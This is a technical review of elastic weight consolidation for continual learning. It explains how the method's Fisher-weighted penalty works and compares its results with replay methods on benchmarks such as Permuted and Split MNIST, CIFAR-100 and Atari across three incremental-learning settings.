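# Where elastic weight consolidation works and where it fails in continual learning benchmarks

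## How elastic weight consolidation works and what its authors showed

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks when the data from earlier tasks are no longer freely available. To keep a neural network from forgetting earlier tasks while it trains on a new one, EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), and a revised version appeared in PNAS the next year. Van de Ven writes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) that a large share of continual learning studies still use EWC as a baseline.

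### Why a network forgets

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

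Suppose a network has learned task A and is then trained on task B. The gradient now comes only from B's data, so training can change the weights that A depends on without any penalty for doing worse on A. Performance on A drops sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting in simple networks after only a little training on new data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The same network can learn both tasks if training interleaves examples of A and B, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity. Weights that work for both tasks exist, but training on the tasks in sequence does not reach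 them.

Experimenters therefore compare continual learning methods with two baselines. The sequential baseline trains on the tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting, and the joint baseline trains on all the data at once. A good method scores well above the sequential baseline and close to the joint one.

The most direct way to approximate joint training is replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new task's training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of examples would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Privacy concerns can also rule out keeping old data (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019, *Three scenarios for continual learning*). EWC keeps each weight's old value and one number for its importance, but no old examples.

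### The penalty

When training on a new task, EWC minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\theta_i$ for the *i*-th weight. $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, and $\theta^*_i$ is the weight's value at the end of training on the old task. $F_i$ is the weight's importance to the old task. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

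Each term in the sum acts like a spring that pulls one weight back towards its old value, with a stiffness proportional to $F_i$, which is why the method is called "elastic". The word "consolidation" comes from neuroscience. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* describes synaptic consolidation as a process that makes connections between neurons harder to overwrite if earlier tasks relied on them.

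Suppose a network has two weights, with importances of 4 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 1$. Moving the first weight by 0.5 adds ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the loss. Moving the second as far adds ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125, a fortieth as much. If the loss on the new task falls by 0.1 for each unit that either weight moves, each weight stops where the gradient of its penalty, $F_i$ times the distance moved, equals 0.1. The first stops after 0.025 and the second after 1.0. If the penalty instead used the same importance for both weights (say 2.05, the average), both would stop after about 0.05. The first weight, which matters more to the old task, would move about twice as far as before, and the second, which could have done most of the new learning, would barely move.

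The importances come from the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's predictions respond to its parameters. EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which gives one number per weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

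In words: take an input *x* from the old task, draw an output *y* according to the probabilities that the trained network assigns, measure how steeply the log-probability of that output changes with weight *i*, square the slope, and average. (Programmers approximate this average in several ways, and the choice affects the results.)

Bayes' rule leads to the same penalty. On this reading, training on A produces a probability distribution over weights, concentrated on the settings that explain A's data well. That distribution then becomes the prior, the starting belief, for task B:

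$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains all the information about A, but nobody can compute it exactly for a real network, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, Aich (2021) derives this step, known as a Laplace approximation, by expanding $\log p(\theta \mid A)$ to second order around its peak. The slope at a peak is zero, which leaves a constant plus a term in the curvature, the logarithm of a Gaussian. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information matches this curvature and requires only first derivatives, so it is easy to compute even for large networks.

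The Fisher information thus serves as the Gaussian's precision, the inverse of its variance. A weight has high precision when only a narrow range of values fits A's data well. The penalty strength does not follow from the derivation. The authors added it to control the trade-off between the tasks, and experimenters usually set it by search.

The Gaussian approximates task A only near one point, so it may be inaccurate once the weights move far from there. Its diagonal precision matrix also treats the weights as independent. If A depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does no harm, but the penalty still rises. Raising both by the same amount does twice the damage that the penalty reflects.

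Kirkpatrick and colleagues reasoned that because large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, one that solves task B probably exists close to the one that solved task A. For a third task, they proposed either a separate penalty for each old task or a single merged one, a step that later work revisited.

### Three settings and two digit benchmarks

Results in continual learning depend heavily on what the model receives at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three settings, which *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) later defined formally. In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task's identity with the input. In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task's identity and doesn't need to infer it, because every task has the same possible outputs. In class-incremental learning, the model must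 choose among all the classes seen so far, including classes it never saw together in training.

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature, both built from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but gives each task its own random shuffling of the pixels, which is the same for every image in that task. Researchers can use either benchmark in any of the three settings.

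| Setting | Question on Split MNIST | Output layer for Split MNIST | Question on Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 0 or 1, given the task? | Multi-headed: a separate pair of units for each task | Which digit, given the shuffling? |
| Domain-incremental | Even or odd? | Single-headed: two units shared by all tasks | Which digit, with the shuffling unknown? |
| Class-incremental | Which of ten digits? | Single-headed: ten units | Which digit, and which shuffling? |

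For an image of a 7, a model in the task-incremental setting receives the label of the fourth task and only has to distinguish a 7 from a 6. In the domain-incremental setting, it only has to classify the digit as odd. In the class-incremental setting, it must also distinguish the 7 from digits in other tasks, such as 1, even though no training batch contained both.

The output layer alone does not identify an experiment's setting, because "single-headed" can describe either of the harder settings. When the task is known at test time, using a separate network for each task would avoid forgetting altogether, so a shared network is worth using only if it is smaller or performs better.

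### Digits, random patterns and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on Permuted MNIST, which is most naturally treated as a domain-incremental problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three shufflings in turn, making 20 passes over each dataset without returning to earlier data. Under plain gradient descent, error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training switched to the second, and it kept growing with further training and tasks. A uniform quadratic penalty, called L2 regularisation in the paper, preserved the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC preserved the first task while still learning the second. Since the uniform penalty is EWC with all importances set equal, EWC's advantage over it can be attributed to the importances.

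Earlier work had achieved reasonable results on no more than two shufflings. The authors compared EWC over a longer sequence with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. For dropout, they used early stopping and searched 50 random combinations of settings, including layer sizes from 400 to 2,000 units. Dropout still did not scale to more tasks, whereas EWC's error rates grew only modestly. This was good evidence that EWC works on one kind of sequence, but Permuted MNIST makes EWC look better than it is, and van de Ven and colleagues report that the field now considers the benchmark too artificial.

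The authors also looked at whether EWC gives each task its own weights or lets tasks share them. In a network with six hidden layers, they compared the Fisher values of two tasks layer by layer, on a scale from 0 (no weights in common) to 1 (the same weights in the same proportions). When the shuffling covered only an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image, the tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. With a 26 × 26 square, the overlap shrank in the early layers, but the tasks still shared weights in the layers near the output, which makes sense because shuffling changes the input but not the ten labels.

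The journal version, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), adds an analysis of a linear network with 1,000 weights that stores random patterns one after another, a case simple enough to solve analytically. At first, the memory of the earliest pattern fades at the same rate with or without EWC. As the number of patterns nears the network's capacity, that memory starts to decay exponentially under plain gradient descent but continues to fade slowly under EWC, so EWC retains more patterns at that point. Past capacity, EWC does worse than plain gradient descent. Its penalties only accumulate, so weights become harder and harder to change, and a saturated network may be unable either to recall old patterns or to store new ones. The researchers did not see this in their other experiments, and they thought this was probably because those networks were well under capacity.

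The Atari experiment used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a video game from screen images and the score by estimating the value of each possible action. Each run used ten games, drawn at random from 19 on which a DQN trained on one game alone could reach human level within 50 million frames. The agent played each game for long stretches, in random order, and returned to games it had played before. Each game counted 0 for random play and 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. The reported results are averages over ten sets of games, with four random seeds for each set.

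Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several games and retained the ability to play them. The penalty for a game took effect only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it, and the scores with and without EWC began to diverge when the agents returned to games protected by the penalty. At each change of game, the agent recomputed the Fisher values from 100 small batches of experience. The penalty strength was set to 400 after a search.

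EWC needs a label for the current game to determine which penalties apply and which one to update. The experimenters supplied this label in one version, and the agent inferred it in the other. To do so, the agent kept a simple statistical model of the pixels for each game it had played and tracked which model best fitted the recent screens. It added a new model whenever an untrained one fitted better than all the existing ones. Supplying the true label improved the score only modestly, so the inference worked fairly well.

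However, the agent had help besides EWC. Every layer had some biases and multipliers specific to each game, and the agent kept a separate short-term replay buffer for each game it had inferred. The experiment is therefore closest to the task-incremental setting, with replay used within each game and EWC used to retain skills across games. The agent also did not match ten separately trained DQNs, even though its network had about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN.

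Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the importance estimates were partly to blame, so they tested them. They trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights at every time step, and recorded its score over ten full episodes. Noise of equal size in all weights lowered the score more than noise shaped by the inverse of the Fisher values, which was larger in weights with small $F_i$. The Fisher values therefore do carry information about which weights matter.

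Then they confined the noise to changes that, according to the Fisher values, should not affect the network's output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as it had under the inverse-Fisher noise, whichever game the agent had learned. The authors concluded that their method was over-confident that some weights were unimportant, and they thought this was probably its chief limitation. The method doesn't penalize changes to a weight with an importance of zero, so training on a new task can move that weight any distance, even if the agent still needs it to play the old game.

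## Two early tests beyond the original benchmarks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues had shown that EWC works on digit images with shuffled pixels and, with extra help, on Atari games. By 2018 two other groups had tested it on harder problems. One added bird images and audio to the digits, and the other mostly used digits but changed the rules of the test. Both found that EWC fails when a network has to learn new classes and tell them apart from the old ones.

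### Five methods on digits, birds and sounds

Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, identified five mechanisms for reducing forgetting and tested them with these methods:

- Regularisation: EWC.
- Ensembling: PathNet, which searches for a good path through a fixed network for each task, then freezes the weights on that path. Each task has its own output layer, so PathNet needs to know the task at test time.
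- Replay: GeppNet, which stores all its training data and replays it while learning something new.
- Dual memory: GeppNet+STM, which also stores everything, but puts inputs it is unsure about into a short-term buffer and trains on them in separate "sleep" phases.
- Sparse coding: the Fixed Expansion Layer (FEL), which lets only some units in a large, fixed layer respond to an input, so that new learning disturbs fewer of the old weights.

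The study used MNIST, CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species, with about 30 training images of each), and 100 classes of ten-second sound clips from AudioSet. Networks trained beforehand on other data had already turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers and each clip into 1,280, and the methods only had to classify these numbers. The baseline was a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 units, and the other methods had roughly the same number of trainable weights. With joint training, the baseline reached 62.1% accuracy on birds and 46.1% on sounds. The study therefore tests how well EWC protects a small classifier on top of fixed features, and provides little evidence about large networks that learn their own features.

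In the first of three experiments, each task applied a different fixed shuffle to the elements of its inputs, as in Permuted MNIST. The second tested class-incremental learning: the network learned half of the classes together and then the rest one at a time. In the third, the network learned to classify birds and then sounds, or the reverse.

Three scores measure the results over a sequence of *T* tasks:

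$$\Omega_{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{\alpha_{\text{base},i}}{\alpha_{\text{ideal}}}\qquad \Omega_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\alpha_{\text{new},i}\qquad \Omega_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{\alpha_{\text{all},i}}{\alpha_{\text{ideal}}}$$

After task *i*, $\alpha_{\text{base},i}$ is the accuracy on the first task, $\alpha_{\text{new},i}$ the accuracy on the task just learned, and $\alpha_{\text{all},i}$ the accuracy on everything so far. Dividing by $\alpha_{\text{ideal}}$, the joint baseline's accuracy on the first task, makes datasets of different difficulty easier to compare. So $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ measures retention, $\Omega_{\text{new}}$ measures new learning, and $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ combines them. (By its formula $\Omega_{\text{new}}$ is plain accuracy. But the scores for permuted birds are around 0.9, far above the 62.1% of joint training,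 so the authors seem to have scaled it there too.)

| Experiment | Data | Sequential baseline, Ω_all | EWC, Ω_all | EWC, Ω_base | EWC, Ω_new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted data | Digits | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.437 | 0.992 |
| | Birds | 0.635 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.869 |
| | Sounds | 0.446 | 0.251 | 0.129 | 0.687 |
| One class at a time | Digits | 0.181 | 0.133 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| | Birds | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.000 |
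| | Sounds | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.580 |
| Two modalities | Birds, then sounds | 0.610 | 0.872 | 0.944 | 0.369 |
| | Sounds, then birds | 0.589 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.588 |

### Where EWC helped

EWC's best results came from the two-modality experiment. When the sequential baseline learned birds and then sounds, its accuracy on birds fell from 61.8% to 20.3%. With EWC it fell only from 64.3% to 58.6%. In the other order, the baseline's accuracy on sounds dropped from 47.7% to 9.1%, while EWC's barely moved, from 47.4% to 47.1%. The price was slightly worse learning of the second task: 36.9% against 41.2% on sounds, and 58.8% against 60.9% on birds. No other method kept the first modality and learned the second in both orders. (The paper's summary gives EWC an average Ω_all of 0.913 here, but the two scores in the table average 0.928.)

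EWC's results on permuted data are much weaker. Compared with the sequential baseline, which has no protection against forgetting, EWC did clearly better on birds, slightly better on digits and far worse on sounds. Its average Ω_all over the three datasets was 0.586, against 0.594 for the baseline.

The digit result is surprising because Kirkpatrick and colleagues had reported success on this kind of test. EWC retained the first task hardly better than the baseline did (Ω_base of 0.437 against 0.434). Kemker and colleagues note that Kirkpatrick's group had used validation data from the earlier tasks to limit forgetting while training on new ones. Kemker's group withheld this data because the other methods did not have it. In a separate check, they put it back, searched over layer sizes and learning rates, and got results similar to the original ones. The EWC penalty needs no old examples,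 but they may have contributed to the success of the original experiment. The check also changed other settings, so it doesn't show how much the old examples helped.

The authors suggest that EWC did well on birds and badly on sounds because it is better at separating data whose features are not redundant. By their measure, 22.0% of the bird features were non-redundant, compared with 10.1% for sounds and 5.0% for digits. The explanation fits the table, but it rests on only three datasets, which differ in many other ways.

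EWC's advantage over plain training on permuted birds disappeared in a further run, in which the authors tuned network size and other settings separately for each method and dataset. Its Ω_all fell from 0.762 to 0.525, below the 0.619 of a tuned sequential baseline. On permuted sounds, EWC scored 0.182 against 0.578. The authors report that tuning did not change their conclusions about which methods were best.

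### Two ways to fail at learning new classes

When digit classes arrived one at a time, the network trained with EWC learned every new class but lost almost all its accuracy on the original five. Its Ω_all was 0.133. A network that always answered with the newest digit would get a sixth of the test right after the first new class, a seventh after the second, and so on down to a tenth, for an average of 0.129.

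Elastic weight consolidation learned none of the 100 new bird classes and lost most of what it knew about the first 100, with an Ω_base of 0.105. On sounds, it learned some new material but retained almost none of the old.

EWC's penalty seems to have been too weak in the digit test and too strong for the network to learn new birds. The paper doesn't include the penalty strength in its list of EWC training settings, so it's unclear whether another value would have struck a better balance between retention and learning. In the tuned run, Ω_all rose to 0.302 on birds and 0.213 on sounds, well above the sequential baseline, because the network kept more of its original classes. But it still learned almost nothing new, with Ω_new at 0.010 on birds and 0.000 on sounds.

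GeppNet, which replays all its stored data, did far better. In the main experiment its Ω_all averaged 0.818 over the three datasets, against 0.087 for EWC and 0.085 for the sequential baseline. It was also expensive:

| | EWC | GeppNet |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, digits | 3.8 MB | 190.1 MB |
| Memory, birds | 8.5 MB | 53.5 MB |
| Memory, sounds | 5.7 MB | 150.4 MB |
| Training time, birds | 13 minutes | 1,123 minutes |

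Some of that time comes from GeppNet's training on one example at a time, not from replay. GeppNet also did not win on permuted data or on two modalities, where its average Ω_all was below 0.3, mostly because it hardly learned the new tasks. FEL also beat EWC at adding classes, averaging 0.347, though it stores no data and used about as much memory as EWC.

### Five requirements for a fair test

Kemker and colleagues urged the field to use larger datasets. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, thought that the design of the experiments mattered more, and that a well-designed test could expose the failure on MNIST. They proposed five requirements, which researchers should either meet or openly say they are setting aside:

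1. Later inputs resemble earlier ones closely enough that the model sometimes confidently mistakes a new thing for an old one.
2. All tasks share one output layer.
3. Nobody tells the model at test time which task an input belongs to.
4. The model cannot freely retrain on old tasks.
5. There are more than two tasks.

The running example is a Mars rover that moves from one kind of terrain to another. It controls the same motors everywhere and can't train again on terrain it has left.

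EWC's successes look weaker when judged by these requirements. Permuted MNIST does not meet the first. The Atari experiment does not meet the fourth, since the agent kept returning to old games. Kemker's two-modality experiment does not meet the fifth because it has only two tasks. Two tasks are easier than many, partly because EWC's importance estimates may become inaccurate once the weights have moved far. The experiment probably fails the first requirement as well, because the features of a sound clip are unlikely to resemble those of a bird image.

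The simplest test that meets all five criteria is single-headed Split MNIST in its class-incremental form. It poses the same kind of problem as Kemker's experiment with classes added one at a time.

Farquhar and Gal ran EWC on it with a network of two hidden layers of 256 units, making 20 passes over each task and estimating the importances from 200 samples. They set the penalty strength to 10 and found that its value made no important difference. They compared EWC with two other methods. The first was variational continual learning (VCL), a close relative of EWC that learns a probability distribution over the weights instead of single values, and uses the distribution learned by the end of one task as the prior for the next. The second was a replay method that trains an image generator on each digit and mixes the generated images into later training.

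EWC and VCL both stayed accurate on only the most recent task. With five tasks of about equal size, that means roughly 20% accuracy over all ten digits. Generative replay reached 96%. VCL improved when it also trained on 40 stored images from each task, but the gain seems to have come entirely from those images. The methods ranked the same way on Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits.

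The authors then gave each task its own output layer without changing EWC's settings, and every method succeeded. In another version, they trained with a shared output layer as before, but at test time blocked every output that did not belong to the right task. Every method succeeded again. Since only the test had changed, the networks must still have been able to tell a 0 from a 1, but they could not recognise that the image was one of those two digits and not, say, a 7.

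This agrees with Kemker's digit result, which a different group obtained by dividing up the classes differently. It has also held up on larger image sets. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) found that standard EWC finished below 21% accuracy in all their class-incremental tests, though EWC with a changed importance estimate did much better.

### Why Permuted MNIST is easy

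If EWC fails so badly here, why does it do well on Permuted MNIST? Farquhar and Gal traced the difference to the first moments of training on a new task. For each output unit *k*, the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to that unit's score is

$$p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class *k*, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Suppose a network has learned the digits 0 to 4 and now sees its first 7. The 7 looks rather like a 1, so the network answers "1" with a probability of 0.99. The gradient at the unit for 1 is then 0.99, and training makes large changes to the weights that the network uses to recognise 1s. If the network had spread its guess evenly over ten digits, that gradient would have been only 0.1. The gradient at the unit for 7 is similar in both cases (about −0.99 and −0.9), so the confident mistake does its extra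 damage to the old class.

EWC's penalty is poorly suited to preventing this. Its gradient for a weight is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$, which is zero when the new task begins and grows only as the weight moves away from its old value. The gradient doesn't depend on the size of the network's errors. Large early errors can therefore move the weights far before the penalty has much effect.

In Permuted MNIST, a digit under a new pixel permutation looks unlike anything the network has seen. The network is therefore less sure of its answers, so the gradients are smaller and the penalty affects training from early on. This makes the benchmark a poor model of most real problems, where new situations tend to look confusingly like old ones.

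Farquhar and Gal tested this account on two pairs of tasks, using VCL rather than EWC. In one pair, the network learned the first five digits and then the last five. In the other, it learned ordinary MNIST and then a shuffled copy. Early in the second task, they measured the entropy of the network's predictions, which is zero when the network is certain and about 2.3 (in natural logarithms) when it gives ten classes equal probability. The average entropy was 0.003 for the split digits and 0.453 for the shuffled ones, so the network was much less certain on the shuffled digits, though still far from guessing evenly. Over 100 runs, the new task's loss also produced much larger gradients in the final layer for the split digits, both in absolute terms and relative to the gradients from the penalty.

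To test whether the penalty was merely too small, they multiplied VCL's penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 on single-headed Split MNIST, and also tried raising it only in the first few passes. Neither change improved performance significantly. They concluded that the penalty pulls the weights in the wrong direction as well as too weakly. The same may well be true of EWC, since the two methods are similar and scored similarly, but the experiment did not test EWC.

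*On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) tested whether a more accurate record of the old task would point the penalty in the right direction. On small two-dimensional problems, it used a very accurate sampling method, which required a lot of computation, to find which weights fit the old data. It then fitted a prior to the samples and used it for the next task. The results were not much better than VCL's because the fitted prior left out regions of weights that the new task needed.

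Later theory supports the view that shuffling pixels is a mild kind of change. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analysed a linear network that learns two tasks in turn with no protection. Let $\rho_a$ be the similarity of the tasks' input features and $\rho_b$ the similarity of the outputs they call for. Retention of the first task is then

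$$1-\rho_a^2\left(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1\right)$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an untrained network. New inputs with familiar outputs, as in Permuted MNIST, correspond to $\rho_a=0$ and $\rho_b=1$, and the formula gives 1. Familiar inputs with new outputs ($\rho_a=1$, $\rho_b=0$) give −1, worse than never having learned the task. A nonlinear network on a modified Permuted MNIST showed the same pattern: it forgot more when the outputs changed than when the pixels did.

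Researchers still use the benchmark. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and Kavehei, 2025) calls it ineffective for continual learning but reports results on it because it is so common.

EWC can fail even when the inputs are unfamiliar. In Kemker's experiment, it did much worse on shuffled sounds than a network with no protection, although shuffling a sound clip's features should make it as unfamiliar to the network as shuffling a digit's pixels. Farquhar and Gal's explanation of why Permuted MNIST is easier than Split MNIST does not account for this result.

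## Results in the three settings, compared with replay

Van de Ven and Tolias ran the same tasks in all three settings in 2019, and van de Ven and colleagues extended the comparison in 2022. Both studies used the same basic network for every method as far as possible. Between settings, they changed only the output layer and what the network had to work out at test time. Earlier studies by Kemker's group and by Farquhar and Gal had found that EWC fails when a network must tell new classes from old ones, but neither had made this comparison.

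### The same network in each setting

The 2022 comparison covers Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. Split CIFAR-100 divides a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes into ten tasks of ten classes. For the digits in Split MNIST, the network had two hidden layers of 400 units. For Split CIFAR-100, it had five convolutional layers, which detect visual features, followed by two layers of 2,000 units. The researchers trained the convolutional layers beforehand on a similar dataset, CIFAR-10, and then froze them, so EWC only had to protect the layers on top.

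Van de Ven and colleagues chose EWC's penalty strength by trying a range of values, scoring each on the test images of all the tasks, and running the best one again with new random seeds (20 for the digits, 10 for the photographs). A real continual learner couldn't do this, because it would need data from every task at once. They acknowledge the problem and say they wanted to give each method its best chance. A badly chosen penalty strength is therefore unlikely to explain EWC's low scores.

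The table compares EWC with two kinds of replay. One stores 100 random examples of each class and trains on equal numbers of stored and new examples at every step. The other is generative replay, which Farquhar and Gal had also tested. Scores are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over all tasks.

| Benchmark | Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
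| Split MNIST | Sequential baseline | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| | EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| | Stored replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| | Generative replay | 99.50 | 95.57 | 90.35 |
| | Joint baseline | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Sequential baseline | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| | EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| | Stored replay | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| | Generative replay | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
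| | Joint baseline | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

In the task-incremental setting, where the network is given the task identity, EWC closes 96% of the gap between the sequential and joint baselines on the digits and 86% on the photographs, and stored replay does no better. In the domain-incremental setting, EWC closes 8% of the gap on the digits and 11% on the photographs, compared with 87% and 72% for stored replay. In the class-incremental setting, EWC closes about 1% on both benchmarks, while stored replay closes 88% and 71%.

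In the task-incremental setting, EWC did no better than a set of small separate networks, one for each task, with the same total number of weights. The separate networks, which cannot forget anything, scored 99.57% on the digits and 76.83% on the photographs. So EWC prevented most of the forgetting, but the tasks gained nothing from sharing a network. Sharing can help, since learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains the network to keep producing its old outputs on the new task's images, reached 78.59% on the photographs.

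### What a score of 20% means

A network that scores 100% on the last of Split MNIST's five tasks and forgets the rest averages 100/5 = 20%. EWC averages 20.64%, a total of about 103 points over the five tasks. If 99 of those points come from the last task, the other four tasks average about 1% each. The Split CIFAR-100 result is similar. EWC averages 8.24%, a total of about 82 points over ten tasks. A separate network scores about 77% on a single task, so if EWC matched that on the last task, the nine earlier tasks would total around 5 points.

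Farquhar and Gal looked at the tasks separately and found that EWC stayed accurate on only the most recent one. The 20% average alone doesn't prove this, because a network that remembered every pair of digits perfectly but guessed at random which pair it was looking at would have the same average.

### Domain-incremental results depend on the benchmark

On Split MNIST, EWC does little better than the sequential baseline in the domain-incremental setting. On Permuted MNIST it does well, as van de Ven and Tolias found with ten shufflings and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

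| Permuted MNIST | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential baseline | 81.79 | 78.51 | 17.26 |
| EWC | 94.74 | 94.31 | 25.04 |
| Generative replay | 92.52 | 95.09 | 92.19 |
| Joint baseline | 97.68 | 97.59 | 97.59 |

EWC closes 83% of the gap in the domain-incremental setting. In a later run of the same benchmark by van de Ven and colleagues, it scored 94.30%, slightly higher than the 93.62% for replay with ten stored examples per class.

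The difference fits Farquhar and Gal's explanation of why shuffled digits are easy. In Split MNIST, a new digit may closely resemble an old one from the other group, as a 3 resembles an 8 when the task is to tell odd digits from even ones. The 2022 version is harder still because it assigns digits to pairs at random, so the two groups are usually arbitrary and the network has to memorise which digits go together.

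Neither benchmark resembles a natural domain-incremental problem, such as recognising the same objects in new lighting. Van de Ven and colleagues note that class-based splits are usually less intuitive or less realistic in the domain-incremental setting. EWC's scores of 94% and 63% are therefore poor predictors of how it would perform on a real change of domain.

The small difference between the first two columns for EWC also understates how much knowing the task can help on Permuted MNIST. The network used the task's identity only in its output layer, but shuffling the pixels matters most in the early layers. When van de Ven and Tolias used the task's identity to switch off a different random set of hidden units for each task, EWC's accuracy rose from 94.74% to 96.94%.

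### Why preserving old knowledge may not be enough

Van de Ven and colleagues hypothesize that weight penalties fail in the class-incremental setting because they give the network no way to compare classes it was never trained on together. Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3. A perfect penalty would preserve the first skill while the network learned the second, but neither task requires the network to tell 1 from 2, which a class-incremental test does. The evidence for this hypothesis is good but incomplete.

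Van de Ven and Tolias found that, in the class-incremental setting, replay with only one stored example per class outperformed every weight penalty they tested, including EWC, on both Split and Permuted MNIST. For Split MNIST, that means storing ten images, which contain little of what the network learned from 60,000 training images but let it compare old classes with new ones during training.

Another method, the generative classifier, compares classes at test time. It trains a separate model of each class on that class's images alone, keeps no old examples, and assigns a test image to the class whose model fits it best. It scored 93.82% on class-incremental Split MNIST and 46.83% on Split CIFAR-100, close to the joint baseline's 49.78%. So a method doesn't have to train on the classes together, as long as it compares them at some point.

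In the experiments in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), weight penalties failed at class-incremental learning even though the network had a pre-trained encoder whose features were good enough to separate the classes. Poor features therefore do not fully explain the failure.

However, the hypothesis doesn't explain why the network assigns nearly everything to the newest classes. If it merely lacked a comparison between 1 and 2, it might mistake either for the other. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats the missing comparison and the preference for new classes as separate problems, called inter-task confusion and task-recency bias. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Smith, Tian and colleagues) traces the bias to the usual classification loss. The network's output probabilities must add up to one, so training that only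 raises the scores of the new classes pushes the scores of the old ones down.

LwF is a counterexample to the strict version of the hypothesis. It stores no old images and only trains the network to preserve its old answers, but it reached 25.57% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, three times EWC's score, though only 21.89% on Split MNIST. EWC also does much better with the modified importance estimate that Liu and Chang proposed. The missing comparison probably limits how well any method of this kind can do, but it doesn't explain why standard EWC falls to the sequential baseline. The bias towards new classes is a better explanation.

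### What replay costs

EWC took more storage than replay in these experiments, although saving storage is a common argument for it. This version of EWC kept a separate set of weight values and importances for every old task. By a rough count from the layer sizes, at four bytes per number, one set takes about 3.8 MB for the digit network and 50 MB for the photograph network. Replay's stored images take about 0.8 MB and 31 MB in total. EWC would compare better with larger images or a smaller network. The amount of replay was generous, though, since 100 examples per class is a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set.

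Replay can be much less effective with fewer stored samples. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, a more elaborate replay method with 200 stored samples scored between 10.5% and 71.1% in the class-incremental setting, depending on the benchmark.

Privacy is a stronger reason to avoid stored examples. A hospital or a phone company may have to delete the data it trained on, and then it cannot keep even one example per class. Smith and colleagues add that generative replay may not solve this, since a generator can memorise sensitive images.

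Generative replay is also hard to do well. It reached 90.35% on class-incremental Split MNIST but only 9.67% on Split CIFAR-100, barely above EWC. In the other two settings on CIFAR-100 it did worse than EWC, even though the generative methods used up to three times as many parameters as the others. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that generating whole images works poorly when the images are complex. A variant that generates the network's internal features instead of whole images scored 25.81%, well below stored replay's 37.57%.

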